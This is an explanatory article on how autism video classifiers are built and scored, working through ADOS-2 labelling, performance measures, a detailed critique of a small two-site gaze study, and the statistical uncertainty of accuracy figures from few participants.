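# How reliable are autism classifiers trained on small clinical video samples?

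## How an autism video classifier is built and scored

Autism, or autism spectrum disorder, is a developmental condition that shows in how a person communicates and relates to others, and in repetitive behaviour, intense narrow interests or unusual reactions to sound, touch and light. An autism video classifier is a computer program that takes video of a person, usually someone playing or talking with an adult, and either classifies the person as autistic or not autistic or scores a single behaviour such as eye contact. Researchers build these programs by machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. Matching those answers is fairly easy, but the purpose is to get the answer right for a new person, and many studies have only a few dozen people from whom to judge whether the program can.

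### Diagnosis and the wait for it

Autism has no medical test, such as a blood test, so doctors diagnose it from developmental history and behaviour, according to *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Many clinicians use the criteria in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. According to the CDC, a child must have persistent difficulties in all three areas of social communication (back-and-forth exchange, nonverbal behaviour such as eye contact and gesture, and relationships) and at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour.

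In England, NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service (NHS), lists what every autism assessment of a child should include. The team asks about the parents' concerns and about life at home and school, takes a developmental and medical history, observes the child directly, carries out a physical examination and considers other explanations, from language disorder and ADHD to hearing loss. It then uses clinical judgement to weigh the evidence. NICE and the CDC both advise clinicians not to rely on any autism-specific tool alone. Researchers call a diagnosis that experienced clinicians reach from all this evidence a best-estimate clinical diagnosis.

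The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026) notes that diagnosis depends on how severe and persistent a person's traits are and how far they impair everyday functioning. Video of one session cannot show how long a difficulty has lasted or how it affects the person at school. NICE also warns clinicians not to rule out autism because a child makes good eye contact or smiles at family members, which is a problem for any program that relies mainly on gaze.

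*An observational study of individual child journeys through autism diagnostic pathways*, which drew on the case notes of 488 children in the NHS, found that a full assessment took an average of 11.5 hours of professional time per child, and diagnosis took an average of 375 days. NICE wants the assessment to start within three months of referral. In June 2026, according to the NHS's *Autism Statistics, July 2025 to June 2026* (2026), 294,792 people in England had an open referral for suspected autism, and 86.8% of them had waited at least 13 weeks. The true number is higher because one provider with 22,900 open referrals in May sent no data for June, and the count leaves out community paediatric services. In the United States, a 2025 survey cited in *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* found that nearly two-thirds of specialty centres had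 waits of more than four months, and about 15% had waits of more than a year or had closed their waiting lists.

Most families own a phone with a camera, but about 84% of US counties lack diagnostic and therapeutic services for autism, according to an estimate quoted in *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* (Washington and Wall, 2023). A video program that picked out the children who most need a specialist, or did part of the specialist's scoring, would free up time at overstretched clinics.

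### The ADOS-2

The video and the training labels usually come from the same procedure, the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, Second Edition (ADOS-2). A trained examiner leads the participant through standard activities for 40 to 60 minutes, watching for particular behaviours, and scores those behaviours afterwards. The activities give the participant reasons to interact socially. In the version for verbally fluent children, they include a construction task, make-believe play, a storybook, and conversations about emotions, friendship and loneliness.

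*Feeling the World Differently* describes five modules, from which the examiner chooses one to suit the participant's age and speech. The Toddler Module is for children of 12 to 30 months who do not yet speak in phrases, and Module 1 is for older children who do not consistently speak in phrases. Module 2 is for people of any age who use phrases but are not fluent. Module 3 is for fluent children and young adolescents, and Module 4 is for fluent older adolescents and adults. A classifier trained on Module 4 interviews has therefore had no examples of toddlers at play. Module 4 has 15 activities and 32 rated items, according to *Predictive model using autism diagnostic observation schedule, second edition for differential diagnosis*.

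Each item covers one behaviour, such as unusual eye contact or the quality of conversation, and the examiner's rating is the item score. *Investigating Autism-Related Symptoms in Children with Prader-Willi Syndrome* gives the scale as 0 for behaviour not generally associated with autism, 1 for mild impairment, 2 for definite impairment and, on some items, 3 for more profound impairment.

A fixed algorithm then turns item scores into a result. The examiner takes a specified subset of the items, changes every 3 to a 2 and adds up the scores, as *Delineating the autistic phenotype in children with neurofibromatosis type 1* describes for Modules 2 and 3. The subset usually has ten items for social affect (social communication and interaction) and four for restricted and repetitive behaviour, so the highest possible sum is 28. Cut-offs on that sum sort participants into autism, autism spectrum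 or non-spectrum, the categories listed in *Why are only some children with autism spectrum disorder misclassified*. Examiners can also convert the sum into a severity score from 1 to 10, which depends less on age and language than the sum does.

The original algorithm for Module 4 shows how much can hang on one rating. It required at least 2 points for communication, at least 4 for social interaction and at least 7 for the two together, according to *Predicting diagnostic outcome in adult autism spectrum disorder*. Someone with exactly 2 and 4 reached both separate cut-offs and missed the combined one by a single point on a single item. (Hus and Lord have since revised this algorithm, and the new version also counts repetitive behaviour.)

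The ADOS-2 reduces an hour of behaviour to a few dozen ratings, then a total, then a category. Researchers train a classifier to reproduce a label, which they can take from the ratings, the total or the category, or from the clinical diagnosis instead. The study's reference standard is the answer they treat as true when they score the classifier.

### From camera to output

Yu, Ruan and colleagues (2024) followed the usual steps in *Video-based Analysis Reveals Atypical Social Gaze in People with Autism Spectrum Disorder*. One of their recordings, for example, is an ordinary video of an adult and an examiner in an ADOS-2 interview. A single camera filmed them from outside the conversation, and the participant wore no eye-tracking equipment. The researchers kept only one activity from the interview, a conversation about social difficulties and annoyance.

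Software then tracks the people in the video. OpenFace, a toolkit for analysing faces, estimates where the eyes are in each frame and which direction they point. OpenPose marks the positions of joints such as shoulders, elbows and wrists. Yu and colleagues also ran the sound through Google's speech-to-text service to find when someone was speaking. The result is a table with one row per frame and columns of angles and coordinates. These values are estimated from pixels, so when the software misjudges a turned head, the error goes into the table.

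Nobody can train a classifier on such a table from a few dozen people without condensing it first, or at least not easily. So the researchers compute features, numbers that each describe the recording as a whole. Yu and colleagues used four aspects of gaze:

- gaze engagement, the share of the time that the participant looked at the examiner
- gaze variance, the average jump in gaze angle from one measurement to the next
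- gaze concentration area, the size in pixels of the spots where the participant's gaze mostly fell
- gaze diversion frequency, how many times a minute the participant looked away from the examiner's face.

The features go to the classifier, in this case a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions ("Is gaze engagement below 50%?") fitted to a random portion of the training examples. Each tree classifies the person, and the forest outputs the majority result. The share of trees that output "autistic" can also serve as a score between 0 and 1. The classifier uses only the features, not the video itself, so two people who behaved quite differently but had similar feature values will get similar outputs.

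Other studies change parts of this sequence. In some of the work that Washington and Wall review, untrained crowd workers or trained analysts watch a home video and answer questions about the child, and only their answers go into the model. The main experiment in *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used no images. A speech recogniser transcribed each session, and a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, proposed item scores from the transcript.

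### Participants, recordings, clips and frames

Dataset sizes in this field can be misleading because researchers count different things. A participant is one person. A recording is one video of one session, and a participant may contribute several. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 30 autistic participants provided 43 recordings, because seven of them gave two each and three gave three each. A clip is a segment lasting seconds or minutes cut from a recording, and a frame is a single still image.

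Lin and colleagues' data show how a small number of recordings can yield many frames and segments. They had 50 recordings of Module 3 sessions, totaling 38.3 hours at 25 frames a second, and divided each session into 16-second segments.

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 48 |
| Recordings | 50 |
| 16-second clips | about 8,600 |
| Frames | about 3.4 million |

There are two fewer participants than recordings because the researchers excluded two files that were identical copies with different scores. An average session yields about 170 clips and 69,000 frames. For judging whether a classifier will work on somebody new, the sample size is 48, even though a paper could truthfully report training on 8,600 clips, which would sound like a large study. The 170 clips from one child show the same face, clothes and habits in the same room, and they all share one ADOS-2 total. They contain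 a lot of information about that child but very little about how autistic children differ from one another.

### Screening, diagnosis and item scoring

A video classifier can serve three purposes, and the evidence that suffices for one may be worth little for another.

Screening sorts a broad group of people into those who should have a full assessment and those who don't need one for now. According to NICE, a positive result on a screening tool may support a referral but can have causes other than autism, and a negative result does not rule autism out. NICE also says that nobody should use these tools to make or exclude a diagnosis. Some false alarms are acceptable in screening if the tool misses few people.

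Diagnosis determines whether a particular person is autistic, usually someone a parent or doctor is already concerned about. Many people who are assessed but aren't autistic have language delay, ADHD or anxiety, and may look autistic in a short video. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* describes a trial in hospital clinics of Canvas Dx, a device that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised to help clinicians diagnose autism or rule it out in children aged 18 to 72 months with developmental delay or similar concerns.

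Item scoring is a narrower task, in which the program proposes a score for one behaviour and a clinician remains responsible for interpreting the scores together. Lin and colleagues studied eight items that depend mostly on speech, and they state that their task "is not autism diagnosis". Other papers separate item scoring from diagnosis less clearly. Yu and colleagues used the item score for unusual eye contact to form groups and train their classifier, but they also describe the classifier as a way to distinguish autistic people from controls. An autistic person can score 0 on that item, so the correct answers to the two tasks can differ.

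### Measures of performance

To find out how well a classifier works on new people, researchers have to keep some participants apart. Training data come from the participants the model learns from. Validation data come from participants used to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide which features to keep. Test data come from participants who had no influence on either step. Small studies seldom have enough participants for a separate test group, so researchers often use cross-validation. They split the sample into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing.

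Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of autistic participants whom the classifier labels autistic. Specificity is the share of the other participants whom it labels not autistic. *Analysis of Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* reports that the ADOS-2 cut-offs had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 71% for diagnosis in one clinic, so a classifier that copied ADOS-2 categories perfectly would also copy those errors. A parent can't work out from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely a child with a positive result is to be autistic, because that also depends on how common autism is among the children tested.

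Plain accuracy is the share of all participants whom the classifier labels correctly. It tends to be the first figure given in abstracts, but it is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity. As a hypothetical example, we can compare two classifiers in a study with 40 autistic and 10 non-autistic participants.

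| Classifier | Autistic, correct (of 40) | Non-autistic, correct (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "autistic" | 40 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Uses the features | 30 | 9 | 78% | 82.5% |

The first classifier ignores the video and always guesses the larger group, yet it has the higher accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is one half, which is what tossing a coin would give on average. Always guessing the larger group is called the majority-guess baseline, and an accuracy figure means little without the baseline's accuracy on the same participants.

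The same reversal occurs in real data. Washington and Wall summarise a study in which Campbell and colleagues recorded how toddlers responded to their names. Only 8% of the 22 autistic toddlers turned in response, compared with 63% of the 82 others. A rule that treats not turning as a sign of autism therefore has a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 63% and a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. Its plain accuracy is about 69%, which is lower than the 79% achieved by calling every toddler non-autistic, even though that would identify none of the autistic toddlers.

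The baseline also varies within a single dataset. For the 48 children in the study by Lin and colleagues, always guessing the most common score is right 75% of the time for stereotyped language, because 36 of them scored 0. For conversation, it is right only 40% of the time, because the scores are more evenly spread. A classifier with 70% accuracy would do worse than this baseline on the first item and much better on the second.

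Many classifiers produce a score, and the researcher picks a threshold above which a score counts as "autistic". A lower threshold catches more autistic participants but also mislabels more of the others. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen autistic participant has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-autistic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If three autistic participants score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two non-autistic participants score 0.6 and 0.2, the autistic participant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A high AUC does not guarantee that the threshold in use is a good one. In this example, a threshold of 0.65 gives a sensitivity of two-thirds and a specificity of 1, while a threshold of 0.3 gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity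 of one half.

Item scores have more than two levels, and scoring a 2 as a 0 is a worse mistake than scoring it as a 1. Lin and colleagues therefore measured agreement with clinicians by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A classifier that always guesses the same score also gets 0, however common that score is.

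## A study of 52 recordings examined in detail

This section goes through the gaze study by Yu and colleagues number by number because small samples, two filming sites and labels from a single item all affect its results. They posted it as a preprint on 1 September 2024, and there appears to be no revised or journal version. Other researchers still refer to it, for example in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (2026), which uses short home videos.

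### The participants and their labels

The 52 recordings show 39 adults. Forty-three of them show 30 autistic adults and were filmed at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The other nine were filmed at West Virginia University and show nine neurotypical adults (people without autism or a similar condition), who were the control group for comparison with the autistic participants.

The labels for the autistic participants came from one ADOS-2 item, B1, on which the examiner rates unusual eye contact. Of these participants' 43 recordings, 37 had a score of 2 and six had a score of 0. Yu and colleagues therefore had three groups: autistic people with unusual eye contact, autistic people without it, and controls.

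An examiner bases the B1 score on the whole session, while the gaze features cover one conversation of about six minutes. Suppose a participant looks away through most of the session but makes ordinary eye contact while talking about annoying colleagues. The examiner would correctly score a 2, and the features would accurately show typical gaze for those six minutes. The classifier would then be trained on an example whose features don't match its label.

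For each comparison, the researchers trained the random forest on a randomly chosen 80% of the recordings and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this for 100 random splits. The largest comparison had 46 recordings, nine of them of controls, so each test set held about nine recordings, of which fewer than two on average were of controls. If the splits were purely random, about one test set in nine had no controls. Averaging over 100 splits reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every split draws on the same nine controls, so averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which nine people took part. The next section quantifies that uncertainty.

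### The three comparisons

The table sets the accuracy of the random forest beside the majority-guess baseline.

| Comparison | Recordings | Majority guess | Random forest | Difference, in recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 score of 2 against controls | 37 and 9 | 80.4% | 83.9% | 1.6 more correct |
| B1 score of 2 against score of 0 | 37 and 6 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 1.3 fewer correct |
| B1 score of 0 against controls | 6 and 9 | 60.0% | 71.6% | 1.7 more correct |

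The forest's overall accuracy of 83.9% comes mostly from recordings of autistic people. It classified only about 38% of the control recordings correctly and put the other neurotypical adults in the group with unusual eye contact. If the test sets had the same mix as the whole sample, the overall figure implies that it classified about 95% of the autistic group's recordings correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, would then be about 67%.

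That is still better than the 50% expected from always guessing the majority group, so the forest detected some difference between the groups. But a training set contained about 30 autistic recordings and only seven controls, and a forest trained on four times as many examples of one group will usually favour that group when the features are unclear. In a clinic, where most people referred have some difficulty but many are not autistic, a specificity of 38% would be close to useless.

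The second comparison is in some ways the most informative. Everyone in it is autistic and was filmed at Caltech, so the classifier cannot score well by telling two universities apart. It has to identify the people whose eye contact an examiner considered unusual, which is what the features are supposed to measure. Its accuracy was 83.1%, lower than the 86.0% it would have achieved by answering "unusual" every time.

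The features may still be useful, because a rule can have lower accuracy than the baseline and still separate two groups fairly well, as in the example of the toddlers who did not turn to their names. But the comparison depends on six recordings, and an average test set contains only one of them. That is too few to show whether the classifier can recognise ordinary eye contact in autistic people.

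In the third comparison, neither group has unusual eye contact, at least according to the examiner's score for the autistic participants. A classifier that measured only the behaviour in B1 should therefore score close to the baseline, but the forest reached 71.6%, about 12 points above it. It may have picked up a subtle difference in gaze that the examiners missed, or the difference between the two sites. The result could also be luck, because with 15 recordings a test set contains only three. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for brain-imaging researchers, cites experiments by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached as much as 70% on small two-group datasets whose labels carried no information.

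### The label-shuffling test

Yu and colleagues also checked their results with a permutation test. They kept each recording's features but shuffled the labels at random, so a recording of a control could now have the label "unusual eye contact". They then repeated the training and testing. Because any remaining connection between features and labels is accidental, the resulting accuracy is what the whole procedure yields when there is nothing to learn.

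Repeating the label shuffle many times gives a spread of accuracies called the null distribution. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe comparing the true-label accuracy with this distribution as a test of whether the classifier has found a real class structure in the data. If 30 of 1,000 shuffles score at least as high as the true labels did, an accuracy that high would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

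In the comparison of 37 autistic recordings with nine controls, the forest scored 75.6% with shuffled labels. Chance accuracy is above 50% here because the groups differ in size. With useless features, a program that always predicts the larger group scores 80.4%, and one that picks labels at random in proportion to their frequency in the training data scores about 68%. A forest trained on noise scores between the two.

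The score with the true labels is therefore 8.3 percentage points higher than with shuffled labels, or about four recordings out of 46. Whether that is a large difference depends on how widely the shuffled scores vary, and Yu and colleagues do not give the number of shuffles. Comparison with the shuffled score also makes the classifier look better than comparison with the majority guess, which it beats by less than two recordings.

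The test has a more serious limit here. In the original data, all the controls came from one site and all the autistic participants from the other, so shuffling the labels breaks their link with both behaviour and site. A classifier that had learned only to recognise the West Virginia camera would pass the test, because it would do very well on the true labels and badly on the shuffled ones. A good result shows that the features are related to the labels, but not what connects them.

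#### Scores below one half

In very small samples, a classifier trained on shuffled labels can have an accuracy below 50%. This looks like a mistake, because a program with no information should do about as well as a coin toss.

The reason is that holding out a recording for testing changes the balance of the training data. Suppose there are ten recordings, five from each group, and each is tested in turn. When a recording from group A is held out, four from A and five from B remain for training. A program with no useful features will favour B, the larger group, and be wrong. When a recording from group B is held out, the program will favour A and be wrong again, so its accuracy is zero.

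The third comparison, with six autistic recordings and nine controls, has a milder version of this. Once one of the six is held out, only five of the other 14 recordings have its label. A program that guesses in proportion to its training labels will then be right 5/14 of the time. For each of the nine controls it will be right 8/14 of the time. Its overall accuracy is

(6/15 × 5/14) + (9/15 × 8/14) = 0.486,

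or just under one half. The same program would get 52% on new people drawn from a population with the same mix, because removing one person from a population doesn't change the proportions.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, analyzed this effect in studies of gene activity, which also tend to have few participants. In their simulations on random data, ten-part cross-validation could give an AUC below 0.3, when the correct value was 0.5. Some of the bias remained even with careful splitting, because dividing a sample of 30 into ten parts puts three people in each, and three people can't be split evenly between two groups.

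The size of the effect depends on the kind of model. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested three kinds on random data, holding out one example at a time. The average AUC was 0.23 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, but 0.48 for random forests. So the forests used by Yu and colleagues are fairly resistant to this effect. Austin and colleagues propose correcting for it by dropping one training example with the opposite label for each example held out, which keeps the proportion of each label in the training set constant.

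This bias makes performance look worse than it is. Parker and colleagues show that it weakens as the real signal gets stronger, so it can lower the shuffled score more than the true one. The permutation test is still fair in that case because both scores come from the same procedure, but the gap between them is a poor guide to how much better than chance a classifier will be on new people.

### Two sites and two cameras

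The Caltech recordings are 720 × 480 pixels at 30 frames a second, and the West Virginia recordings are 1920 × 1080 pixels at 60 frames a second. Since every autistic participant was recorded at one site and every control at the other, a program that read only the frame rate from the file could separate the two groups perfectly. The random forest used four gaze features instead of the frame rate, but at least some of those features depend on the camera.

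Gaze variance, the average jump between measurements, is the clearest example of a feature that depends on frame rate. A gaze moving at 12 degrees a second moves 0.4 degrees between frames at 30 frames a second and 0.2 degrees at 60. The same behaviour therefore gives a value twice as large at Caltech, where the frame rate was 30.

Tracking error complicates this. OpenFace estimates the gaze angle separately for each frame, and each estimate is slightly off. If the errors in neighbouring frames are independent, the recorded angle jumps even when the eyes are still, and this jump does not shrink when the frames are closer together. Suppose these errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of σ degrees, and the true movement between frames is d degrees. The root-mean-square recorded jump is then √(d² + 2σ²). The next table applies this formula to the same hypothetical person, whose gaze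 moves at 12 degrees a second in front of both cameras.

| Tracking error | Jump at 30 frames a second | Jump at 60 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40° | 0.20° |
| 1° at both sites | 1.47° | 1.43° |
| 1° at Caltech, 0.5° at West Virginia | 1.47° | 0.73° |
| 1° at Caltech, 1.5° at West Virginia | 1.47° | 2.13° |

The frame rate hardly matters if the tracking error is one degree at both sites, but if the errors differ, the site with worse tracking gets the larger gaze variance, whatever the participants do. The sharper West Virginia picture probably helped the software find the pupils, but a camera running at 60 frames a second has less time to gather light for each frame, and the seating, the lighting and the size of the face in the picture also matter. Without a measurement of tracking error at each site, nobody can tell whether the cameras raised or lowered the controls' gaze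 variance, or whether they exaggerated or hid a real difference between the groups.

In *Characterizing gaze position signals and synthesizing noise during fixations in eye-tracking data*, Niehorster, Zemblys and colleagues (2020) compared five eye trackers while people kept their gaze on one spot. They measured the root mean square distance between successive gaze positions, which is closely related to gaze variance. The median distance was 0.019 degrees on the best device and 0.55 degrees on the worst, almost 30 times as large. They also cite a finding by Blignaut and Beelders that this measure changes when the same data have a different sampling frequency. Dividing each distance by the time between frames might remove part of the problem, but Niehorster and colleagues say this needs more testing. The division would also double the contribution of tracking error at 60 frames a second compared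 with 30.

Gaze tracking from video has much larger errors than tracking with a dedicated eye tracker. Valtakari, Hessels and colleagues (2023), in *A field test of computer-vision-based gaze estimation in psychology*, tested OpenFace in nearly ideal conditions. Nine adults faced a high-resolution camera running at 60 frames a second and looked in turn at nine points on a screen, arranged in columns 11 degrees apart and rows 7 degrees apart. When participants moved only their eyes, the three columns were distinguishable in 11 of 18 recordings and the three rows in five. Conditions are less favourable in an ADOS-2 interview, where people turn their heads, gesture and look down, and the camera is off to one side.

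Two of the other features have similar weaknesses. Yu and colleagues measured the gaze concentration area in pixels, and a West Virginia frame has six times as many pixels as a Caltech frame. Unless the researchers rescale the frames to a common size, the same spot on the examiner's face covers more pixels in one set of recordings than in the other. Tracking error alone can raise gaze diversion frequency. When the estimated gaze is near the edge of the examiner's face, a small error can move it over the edge and back, and there are twice as many chances for this at 60 frames a second as at 30. Gaze engagement, as a share of time, does not depend directly on the frame rate, but it does depend on tracking accuracy.

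The groups also differed in who was in them. Men made up 24 of the 30 autistic participants and three of the nine controls. A rule that called every man autistic and every woman neurotypical would be right for 24 of 30 and six of nine, a balanced accuracy of 73%. That is higher than the 67% or so that the gaze features achieved, though it counts participants where the classifier's figure counts recordings. If men and women differ in how they look at an examiner, the forest could have learned some of that difference and counted it as autism. (A later section deals with confounds of this kind more generally.)

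The study's classifier did not behave as if it had found an easy shortcut, since one that could fully distinguish the cameras would not have misclassified most of the controls. The four features may well contain a little information about gaze, the cameras and sex, but 46 recordings are too few to show how much about each.

### Participants who appear more than once

Ten of the autistic participants gave two or three recordings each, 23 in all. If researchers split recordings at random, they will often train and test a classifier on different recordings of the same person. With 46 recordings and a test set of nine, if one of a person's two recordings is in the test set, there is about an 82% chance that the other is in the training set. If the person has three recordings, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set.

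People's gaze habits persist, so a classifier could do well on a person's second recording by matching it to the first, without learning anything that applies to new people. That could raise accuracy only for the autistic group in this study, because each control gave one recording.

Yu and colleagues considered the problem and state that their results were similar when they used unique participants. That is reassuring on this point and makes sense, because four summary numbers identify a person much less well than a picture of a face does. Using unique participants also reduces the sample from 52 recordings to 39 people, with the same nine controls at the same site.

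Repeated recordings of the same person can also affect the permutation test. If researchers shuffle the labels recording by recording, one person's two recordings can end up with different labels, which makes the shuffled data harder to learn than the real data. The score on the shuffled data is then too low, which makes the real score look better than it should. Researchers can avoid this by shuffling labels by participant, so that a person's recordings still share a label if they did before.

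### A second study with the same groups

A month later, several of the same researchers published stronger evidence about the two sites. In *Can micro-expressions be used as a biomarker for autism spectrum disorder?*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for micro-expressions, facial movements that last a fraction of a second. They used 42 Caltech recordings of 33 autistic participants and nine West Virginia recordings of controls. Their software found moments that might contain a micro-expression, turned the face images into features, classified each moment, and then classified each person by majority vote. To even out the groups, they added altered copies of the control recordings, such as mirrored or brightened ones.

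The classifier reached 97.3% accuracy in distinguishing autistic participants from controls. Ruan and colleagues then found that it relied most on areas around the edges of the image, not on the face. When they covered the middle of the face and ran the classification again, accuracy barely fell, even though the classifier could no longer read facial expressions. They concluded that the high accuracy came mainly from "learning the biases between the two databases".

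Their result shows that recordings from these two sites differ enough for an image classifier to separate them almost perfectly without using behaviour. It doesn't show that the gaze classifier also relied on the background or picture quality, which images capture far more directly than four gaze features can.

Ruan and colleagues also report average IQ scores of 96 for the autistic group and 125 for the controls, a gap of nearly two standard deviations on the usual IQ scale. The samples in the two studies differ slightly, but they come from the same sites, and each includes nine controls, three of them men. Anything in the interview that varies with IQ could also separate the groups, such as how long someone pauses to think before answering, when people often look away.

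Like Yu and colleagues, they tried to predict item scores within the Caltech recordings alone, where the classifier could not use differences between sites. For B1, combining the three best activities gave an accuracy of 83.1%, the same as the gaze features achieved on their 43 recordings. For most of the 13 social items they tried, including B1, the classifier did about as well with shuffled labels as with the real ones. The one exception was insight into social relationships, with an accuracy of 66.4%.

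## How uncertain an accuracy figure is when participants are few

Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of people in the long run, and many research teams each test it on 20 people. Their results will average 80%, but about one team in five will get 90% or more, and about one in five will get 70% or less, only because of who took part. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. If each team tested 200 people, hardly any would get 90% or more.

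Unlike sampling error, bias pushes results in the same direction however large the study is. In Yu and colleagues' study, each group was filmed at a different site, so filming thousands more people in the same way would not have separated the effects of autism from differences between the cameras. A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so if a study is biased, the true accuracy may lie well outside it.

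### Intervals for small groups

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. For a share such as accuracy, sensitivity or specificity, the Wilson interval works well even with few participants. If p is the observed share, n is the number of participants and z is 1.96, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

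In *Using 2D video-based pose estimation for automated prediction of autism spectrum disorders*, Kojovic, Natraj and colleagues (2021) classified 55 of 68 children correctly, or 80.9%. The formula gives (0.837 ± 0.098)/1.056, an interval from 70% to 88%. A classifier that is wrong about anywhere from one child in eight to three in ten could have produced this result. Half of the 68 children were autistic, so sensitivity and specificity are each based on only 34 children and have wider intervals.

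| Result | Correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kojovic and colleagues, accuracy | 55 of 68 | 80.9% | 70% to 88% |
| Kojovic and colleagues, sensitivity | 29 of 34 | 85.3% | 70% to 94% |
| Kojovic and colleagues, specificity | 26 of 34 | 76.5% | 60% to 88% |
| Yu and colleagues, specificity | about 3.4 of 9 | 38% | 15% to 68% |

The last row converts the forest's average accuracy of 38% on control recordings to 3.4 correct out of nine. There are too few controls to tell whether the classifier mislabels most neurotypical people or gets two-thirds of them right.

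The smaller group also limits how precisely anyone can know the balanced accuracy. The forest was right about roughly 95% of the 37 autistic recordings and 38% of the nine control recordings, so the standard error of the average of those two rates is about

½ √(0.95 × 0.05/37 + 0.38 × 0.62/9) = 0.083

By a rough calculation, the balanced accuracy of 67% could be anywhere between 50% and 83%, so the study barely rules out random guessing. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the controls. Ten times as many autistic recordings would reduce the margin of error only from 16.2 points to 15.9.

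Many researchers use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that it is unreliable in small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. If a classifier gets nine out of nine controls right, the Wald interval has zero width, which wrongly implies no uncertainty. A classifier that mislabels a third of all controls would still get nine in a row right with a probability of (2/3)⁹, or 2.6%. A 95% interval conventionally leaves out 2.5% at each end, so nine perfect results are still compatible with a false-positive rate of about a third.

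The AUC is no more precise than accuracy. With 34 participants in each group and an AUC of 0.85, the standard-error formula that Whittle and colleagues use gives an interval from about 0.76 to 0.94.

### Clips, repeat recordings and repeated splits

In *Video-audio neural network ensemble for comprehensive screening of autism spectrum disorder*, Natraj, Kojovic and colleagues (2024) used recordings of ADOS sessions with 160 children aged 1 to 5. They trained neural networks on 80 of the children and tested them on the other 80, with 40 autistic and 40 typically developing children in each set. One network classified five-second clips of stick figures that OpenPose had extracted from the video. Another classified ten-second clips of the whole soundtrack, including the adults' voices and the noise of the toys. The researchers then combined the clip results into a single classification for each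 child.

The video test set had 44,796 clips, or about 560 per child. Treating those clips as independent would make an accuracy of 80% seem to have a margin of error of only ±0.4 points. But Natraj and colleagues report accuracy per child, and for 80 children the interval around 80% runs from 70% to 87%.

Clips of the same child add little because they resemble one another. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

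1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of clips per participant and ρ, the intraclass correlation, describes how alike the results for one participant's clips are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than clips of different people and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the number of clips by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent clips that would be equally informative. For the 44,796 test clips, a few possible values of ρ give these results:

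| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57 | 787 |
| 0.3 | 169 | 266 |
| 0.5 | 280 | 160 |
| 1 | 560 | 80 |

These figures apply to accuracy per clip. For accuracy per child, the sample size is 80 whatever the value of ρ. If ρ is 0.5, doubling the number of clips per child raises the effective sample size for accuracy per clip from 159.7 to 159.9, while doubling the number of children doubles it. Longer footage can still improve a classifier, because averaging more clips gives a steadier score for each child, but it adds little information about how the classifier will perform on other children.

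The same formula applies to repeat recordings. If 30 people give two recordings each and ρ is 0.8, the design effect is 1.8, and the 60 recordings provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

Repeating the random split doesn't add participants either. Suppose the choice of participants gives accuracy a standard deviation of 5 points, and the way they are split independently contributes a standard deviation of 8. A single split then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 8²), or 9.4 points. Averaging 100 splits reduces this to √(5² + 8²/100), or 5.1 points, but no number of splits can bring it below 5. Averaging is still worth doing, but a researcher who calculates the margin of error from the splits alone would get 1.96 × 8/√100, or ±1.6 points, when the real margin is about ±10.

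### The error of cross-validation

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far cross-validated accuracy can be from true accuracy. He simulated two groups whose data overlapped enough that a simple classifier would reach 75% accuracy, and estimated its accuracy by cross-validation on samples of different sizes. He then tested the same kind of classifier on 10,000 new cases, which gave its true accuracy almost exactly. He combined these simulations with experiments on brain-imaging data and arrived at typical errors of ±15 percentage points for a sample of 30, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. These ranges cover 90% of results, so 95% intervals would be wider.

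A binomial calculation like the one behind the Wilson interval gives a margin of error of only ±7 percentage points for a sample of 100. Varoquaux calls this a best case because it assumes independent observations and ignores the variation that comes from training the model. The intervals in the first table are therefore probably too narrow for the forest, which Yu and colleagues retrained for every split.

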